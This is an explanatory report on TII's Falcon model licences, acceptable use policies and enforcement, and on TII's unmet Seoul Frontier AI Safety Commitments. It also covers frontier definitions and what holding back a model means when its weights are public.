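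*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, an April 2024 Stanford study by Klyman, examined the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which had released the weights of their main models. Klyman concluded that strict enforcement is "near impossible" when people run a model on their own machines. Nobody had tested in court whether developers could enforce the restrictions in RAIL licences, and few people were paid to enforce them. Developers with closed models have better enforcement tools but disclose little about how they use them. In an earlier Stanford study, only three of ten leading developers explained how they enforced their policies.

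Klyman put TII among the developers with fairly minimal policies. Stability AI, which also released weights, had more than 45 itemised prohibitions. Six developers explicitly banned weapons-related content. TII did not, but its general rules against illegal and harmful uses would cover many of the same cases. A longer list would have made TII's policy clearer, but would not have helped it detect violations.

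TII set stricter terms for its own mobile app, where it runs the model itself. In terms that took effect in November 2025, TII (2024) prohibited a longer list of activities, including promoting terrorism or self-harm and trying to bypass safety systems. It also reserved the right to suspend users without notice and chose UAE law and courts for disputes.

The best argument for the policy is that it can work without enforcement. As Klyman pointed out, most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule even if nobody is checking. Companies are also easier to sue and tend to avoid legal risk. A bank's lawyers would probably stop a marketing team from using Falcon-180B in a way that plainly broke its licence. But the bank already has good reasons to avoid defamation or fraud. The person writing false stories about the doctor is already ignoring the law and probably won't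 care about a licence.

Such a person could also use Falcon-40B, which was weaker but had no use restrictions. TII had released it only four months before the stronger model and left it online under Apache 2.0.

The hosting clause is much easier to enforce than the use policy. A company selling access to Falcon-180B has to advertise, so TII could find it with a web search and write to its legal department. Control over hosts could also have helped with safety, because a host can see what its customers ask for and cut off those who misuse the model. TII could have made monitoring a condition of permission to host, but its published explanation of the clause is about who may make money from shared access.

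### From Falcon 2 to the models of 2026

TII dropped the hosting clause from the Falcon 2 licence in May 2024, the month Johnson left, and did not restore it in the next two licences. The clause had probably become less valuable, because Falcon 2 is far smaller than Falcon-180B and many customers could run it themselves instead of using a shared service.

| Licence | Date | Royalty | Use policy | Permission needed for |
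|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon LLM License | May 2023 | 10% of revenue above $1 million | No | All commercial use |
| Apache 2.0, for Falcon-40B | 31 May 2023 | None | No | Nothing |
| Falcon 180B TII License | September 2023 | None | Yes | Shared hosting, on separate terms |
| Falcon 2 and Falcon Mamba licences | May and August 2024 | None | Yes | Nothing |
| TII Falcon License | December 2024 | None | Yes | Nothing |

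The last of these is a general licence that TII can attach to any model. The accompanying *Acceptable Use Policy* (TII, 2024) has the same four prohibitions as the policy for Falcon-180B. The licence also keeps the credit line. NVIDIA's *falcon3-7b-instruct*, a page where people can try one of the Falcon 3 models, states that the model uses technology from TII. Under the terms for Falcon-180B, NVIDIA would have needed permission to offer a shared service like this.

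TII used the term "open source" more loosely as its licences became less restrictive. On its website, it calls both Falcon 2 and Falcon Mamba open source, although users of either must accept a use policy. In September 2023, it had described a model with the same kind of restriction as "open access".

Independent reviewers have not accepted the new usage. OSAI Index's *Falcon*, an entry in a European index of AI model openness, assessed Falcon-H1, which TII released in May 2025. It credited TII with publishing the weights and describing its hardware, but called the licence "not an open license". It found no training code and only a small sample of the training data. These gaps limit how far outsiders can study or reproduce the model, and an open licence would not have fixed them.

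TII has used different licences for its 2026 releases. In January it released Falcon H1R 7B, a model for mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026) reported that it was open source under the Falcon TII License, which repeats the problem with Falcon 2. Falcon Perception is under Apache 2.0, according to TII's documentation, *Falcon Perception*. This small model finds and outlines whatever a user describes in an image, even in a crowded scene. It has obvious uses in surveillance, yet TII attached no use policy to it, so TII does not seem to reserve the policy for the models that are easiest to misuse.

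In October TII added Falcon-Emirati, designed for the Emirati dialect, along with a speech-recognition model and one that reads Arabic text in images. In November the licensing section of TII's website listed none of the three, and it described Falcon-H1R and Falcon Perception without naming their licences. A company that wants to build on a recent Falcon model has to check the terms on that model's download page.

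## What did Johnson say about governing AI, and what did TII promise in Seoul?

Johnson said little in public about governing AI, and he neither called for nor opposed a particular law. On 21 May 2024, TII was among the first 16 AI developers to sign the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025 explaining how it would assess severe risks and when it would hold a model back, but it does not appear to have done so.

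### Responsible governments and unavoidable misuse

In his June 2023 blog post for The Times of Israel, Johnson began by asking whether AI's potential harms outweigh its benefits. He answered that the dystopia of 1980s science fiction films "still seems far-fetched" because modern governments were approaching AI responsibly. His example was Israel, which had published principles for responsible AI research in late 2022 and decided to form working groups on a national policy. Officials and businesspeople there also discussed the subject often, and he thought this collaboration would ensure responsible research.

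Johnson's reassurance depends on how governments behave rather than on any limit to what AI can do, so it weakens if governments become careless. His evidence was also thin, because the working group he cited had yet to report and so could not have restrained anybody. He mentioned an official's aim of making Israel an AI superpower as a sign of how seriously the country took the field, but he did not consider that competition between would-be superpowers might make their governments less careful.

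Johnson made the other remark in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's NextTech series, in answer to questions about how leaders should prepare for new technologies and what ethical issues rapid adoption raises. The piece is undated but links to the magazine's coverage of his September 2023 talk. He said it would be "interesting to see the kinds of regulations that come down". He noted that Elon Musk and others had called for regulation, but did not say whether he agreed. He added that, whatever the rules, "there are always opportunities for misuse of things".

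Johnson's remark is true, but it supports few conclusions. Countries keep laws against fraud because they reduce it, even though they have not ended it. Someone could use the remark to argue for leaving developers alone, since rules will fail anyway, or for demanding safeguards before release, since rules will not catch everyone, but Johnson drew neither conclusion.

His two remarks are compatible if governments can prevent a catastrophe while some misuse continues. Tolerating some misuse is reasonable for email scams, because stopping 99 attempts out of 100 prevents most of the damage, but not when a single successful attempt could kill thousands of people. Johnson did not say which kind of misuse he meant, or who should be responsible for the misuse of a model that TII had given away.

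### The round table at the World Governments Summit

Johnson was also a delegate at a round table on AI regulation that the UAE hosted at the World Governments Summit, the annual conference where TII launched the Falcon Foundation. *Towards a Future of Responsible AI*, the UAE government's white paper on the discussion, is undated. But it refers to Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 as a past event and lists Johnson as TII's chief executive, a post he left in May 2024, so the round table must have taken place in February 2024.

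The 33 delegates included Al Bannai, government ministers from Egypt and Colombia, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Yann LeCun of Meta. The white paper attributes opinions only to unnamed "delegates" or to "the Assembly", so it shows who attended with Johnson, but not what he said or whether he spoke.

The delegates favoured a global ethical code, and thought it more practical to legislate on how people use AI than on how developers build it. They expected heavy-handed regulation to drive work to the countries with the fewest rules and to help bad actors, who would ignore the rules. In its conclusion, the UAE government recommended relying on existing regulatory frameworks and making AI open source "wherever and whenever possible". A more far-reaching proposal was to create a "digital trust" industry that would verify models and quantify their risks.

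The main argument for openness was a comparison with Linux, the free operating system that runs phones, cars and much of the internet. Delegates pointed out that Linux is safe and reliable even though nobody regulates it or has sued its creator over a fault. The comparison supports their preference for regulating use, because a carmaker that installs Linux must still meet the safety rules for cars. But a criminal who downloads a language model has no product for a regulator to inspect, and there is no fault to repair if the model does exactly what the criminal asks.

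Delegates also argued that AI was nothing to fear because language models could not reason, plan or understand the physical world. They expected major progress on these limits within five years. This argument for light regulation has weakened considerably, since two years later Anthropic restricted a language model because of its hacking ability.

### What the signatories agreed to do

Three months after the round table, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. The first signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and two Abu Dhabi organisations, TII and G42. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, counted TII among the "smaller AI players". AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archive copy of the full text.

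A developer building a model that might, for example, help people attack computer networks must assess that risk before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. The assessment should cover foreseeable misuse and how well the developer's safeguards work.

The developer then sets a threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. For example, it might decide that the model must not enable an untrained person to shut down a hospital's network. It has to explain how it chose the threshold, give specific examples of intolerable situations and monitor how close the model is to them.

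Next, the developer explains how it will keep the risk below the threshold, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or protecting its weights from theft. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer may continue only if it judges that safeguards will bring the remaining risk back below the threshold. If safeguards cannot do this, the developer promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

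Signatories also promised to assign responsibility for this work internally, report publicly on how they carry it out, and explain what part outsiders play in checking it. They may withhold details that would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, if the harm from publishing them would be disproportionate to the benefit. According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), they had to set all this out in a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

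The developer sets its own threshold and judges its own model, so it could choose a threshold that no model will ever reach. The main protection against this is publication, which lets outsiders read the threshold and object. If a signatory has not published a framework, outsiders cannot check whether it is keeping its other commitments.

The commitments also let "home governments" advise on thresholds and receive information too sensitive to publish. This is a weaker check on TII than on a private company, because the officials TII would consult have a stake in Falcon's success. The government of Abu Dhabi funds TII, and Al Bannai, who heads the council that oversees TII, also advises the UAE's president on advanced technology.

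There is no penalty for breaking the commitments. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the scientific report for the summit, called them an important step but told Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". An earlier agreement had already given reason for doubt. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited an April 2024 Politico report that four major developers had agreed at the previous summit to let governments test their models before release, but three had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute access.

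### A new chief executive on the same day

TII announced on 21 May 2024, the day the commitments came out, that Najwa Aaraj was succeeding Johnson. The announcement mentions Falcon, a race between a self-driving car and a former Formula 1 driver, and a $1.5 million grant for research on making rain, but not Seoul. Al Bannai thanked Johnson for "invaluable contributions" to TII. Neither he nor Aaraj commented on the commitments, and the announcement does not quote Johnson.

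The commitments list the organisations that signed but not the people who agreed on their behalf. The governments must have approached TII before the summit, so TII probably decided to sign during Johnson's last weeks as chief executive. Johnson or his superior, Al Bannai, could equally have made that decision. Without a statement from either man, the signature is evidence of TII's position, not Johnson's. There is also no evidence that the signing was connected to the change of chief executive.

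The deadline for the framework came almost nine months into Aaraj's term. Missing it was not Johnson's failure.

### TII's missing framework and G42's published one

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of the frameworks. As of December 2025, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed TII, Mistral AI, Inflection AI and three Chinese companies as the signatories that had not published one. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

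By then there were 20 signatories, because more organisations had joined after Seoul. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counted eight of the 20 as failing to keep their promise. Ten of the original 16 had published frameworks. In December 2025 TII's framework was ten months overdue, and TII does not appear to have published one since.

G42, the other signatory from the UAE, did publish a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored it and 11 others against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, so outsiders could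 not predict what they would do.

On the criterion of having a senior executive in charge of risk, G42 scored 25 per cent because its framework mentions a similar role without describing it in detail. The median score was zero. The study measures what companies wrote, not what they did, so G42 may be more or less careful than its framework suggests. Outsiders can still compare G42's conduct with the framework.

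TII's support for open models does not explain the difference. Meta, which has released the weights of its Llama models, published a framework. G42 also promotes open models. In July 2026 it joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia started, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that "frontier open models are essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

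TII has a better excuse in the definition of frontier AI, which may not cover any of its models.

### Is any Falcon model "frontier AI"?

The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which AGORA's copy defines as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities ...".

Falcon-180B came closest to meeting the definition. TII's own researchers placed it behind GPT-4, although Johnson called it the world's most powerful AI model in autumn 2023, a rank that would easily have qualified. The model also came out eight months before the commitments existed. When TII signed, its newest model was the much smaller Falcon 2. Falcon-7B, the smallest of the 2023 models, was never near the frontier. Epoch AI gives it a capability score of 94, against 96 for a Meta model of the same size released two months earlier, a gap well within the margin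 of error.

Falcon is further behind now. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, ranked the French model Mistral Large 4 as the most intelligent from outside the United States and China, so no model from the UAE was ahead of it. Falcon-H1R 7B, the reasoning model that TII released in January 2026, has uneven results. According to LLMBase's *tii-uae Models*, which repeats Artificial Analysis's data, it scored 80 per cent on a 2025 mathematics competition, 10.8 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many disciplines, and 2.3 per cent on a hard set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer.

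TII designed this model for efficiency. Aletihad's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* emphasised its low computing costs and found chatting with it much like chatting with GPT-4. The comparison was meant as praise, but GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

The three models from October 2026 are even more specialised. Al Bayan reported that Falcon-Emirati scored 84.83 per cent on a test of the Emirati dialect, including its poetry and figures of speech, and beat every open-source model in the comparison. The speech-recognition model has only 1.6 billion parameters. Hacid said TII had chosen areas where Arabic AI still had a lot of room to grow. The models are not frontier AI, but they may be more useful to people in the UAE than another general chatbot.

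The UAE's most ambitious open models may come from outside TII. In September 2026, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence introduced K2 Horizon, a family of six models billed as the world's largest "fully open" ones, according to *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (Combs, 2026). The university was not among the 20 signatories.

On the ordinary reading, the duties to assess risks, set thresholds and hold back do not currently apply to any Falcon model. TII could also argue that it has nothing to put in a framework, because the framework is meant to show how a signatory has handled its frontier models responsibly.

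That argument is weaker, because TII was no closer to the frontier when it signed and still agreed to a deadline. A developer behind the frontier also needs a way to notice when it catches up, which is part of a framework's purpose. In a short document, TII could state which test results would make it treat a Falcon model as frontier AI, report that no current model reaches them, and name who would decide what to do if one did. METR has drafted an example for this situation, called "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI".

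### Holding back when the weights are public

If TII did build a frontier model, the promise to hold back would be harder for it to keep than for a company with a closed model. That company could start with a few customers and widen access only if its safeguards worked, while a developer that publishes weights has to decide on full access at once.

Stelling and colleagues divide safeguards into three groups. One group, containment measures, protects the weights from theft and serves no purpose once the developer has published them. Another, deployment measures, includes filters, monitoring and training the model to refuse. These measures, like TII's acceptable use policy, offer little protection once other people have the weights.

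That leaves what they call assurance processes, which produce positive evidence that a model is safe. For an open-weight model, the most convincing evidence would be that it cannot do the dangerous thing even after an expert retrains it to do so. The developer therefore has to attempt this retraining before release.

It also needs a margin for error, because other people may later build software around the model that makes it more capable, or find new ways to misuse it. A closed developer can respond with new safeguards, but an open developer can only add them to future releases.

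In the hospital example, two developers with identical models and thresholds could therefore reach opposite decisions. The closed developer might block requests for help with attacks, test the block thoroughly and conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. The open developer could not count on the block, so it would have to keep the weights private.

The commitments do not state this explicitly. They mention security for model weights twice, both times for "unreleased" weights, and contain no separate rule on when a developer may publish weights. A signatory has to infer that the promise to hold back may rule out publishing weights while still allowing other access to the model.

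TII could offer that other form of access through its own service, Falcon Chat, where it can monitor users and switch a model off. It still publishes weights, and Scientific Computing World reported that it put those of Falcon-H1R 7B on Hugging Face. If it kept a dangerous model on Falcon Chat instead, it would give up some of the reputation that Al Bannai hoped to gain from open release. TII would be most tempted to release the weights of its best model, and it has not published a threshold for withholding them.
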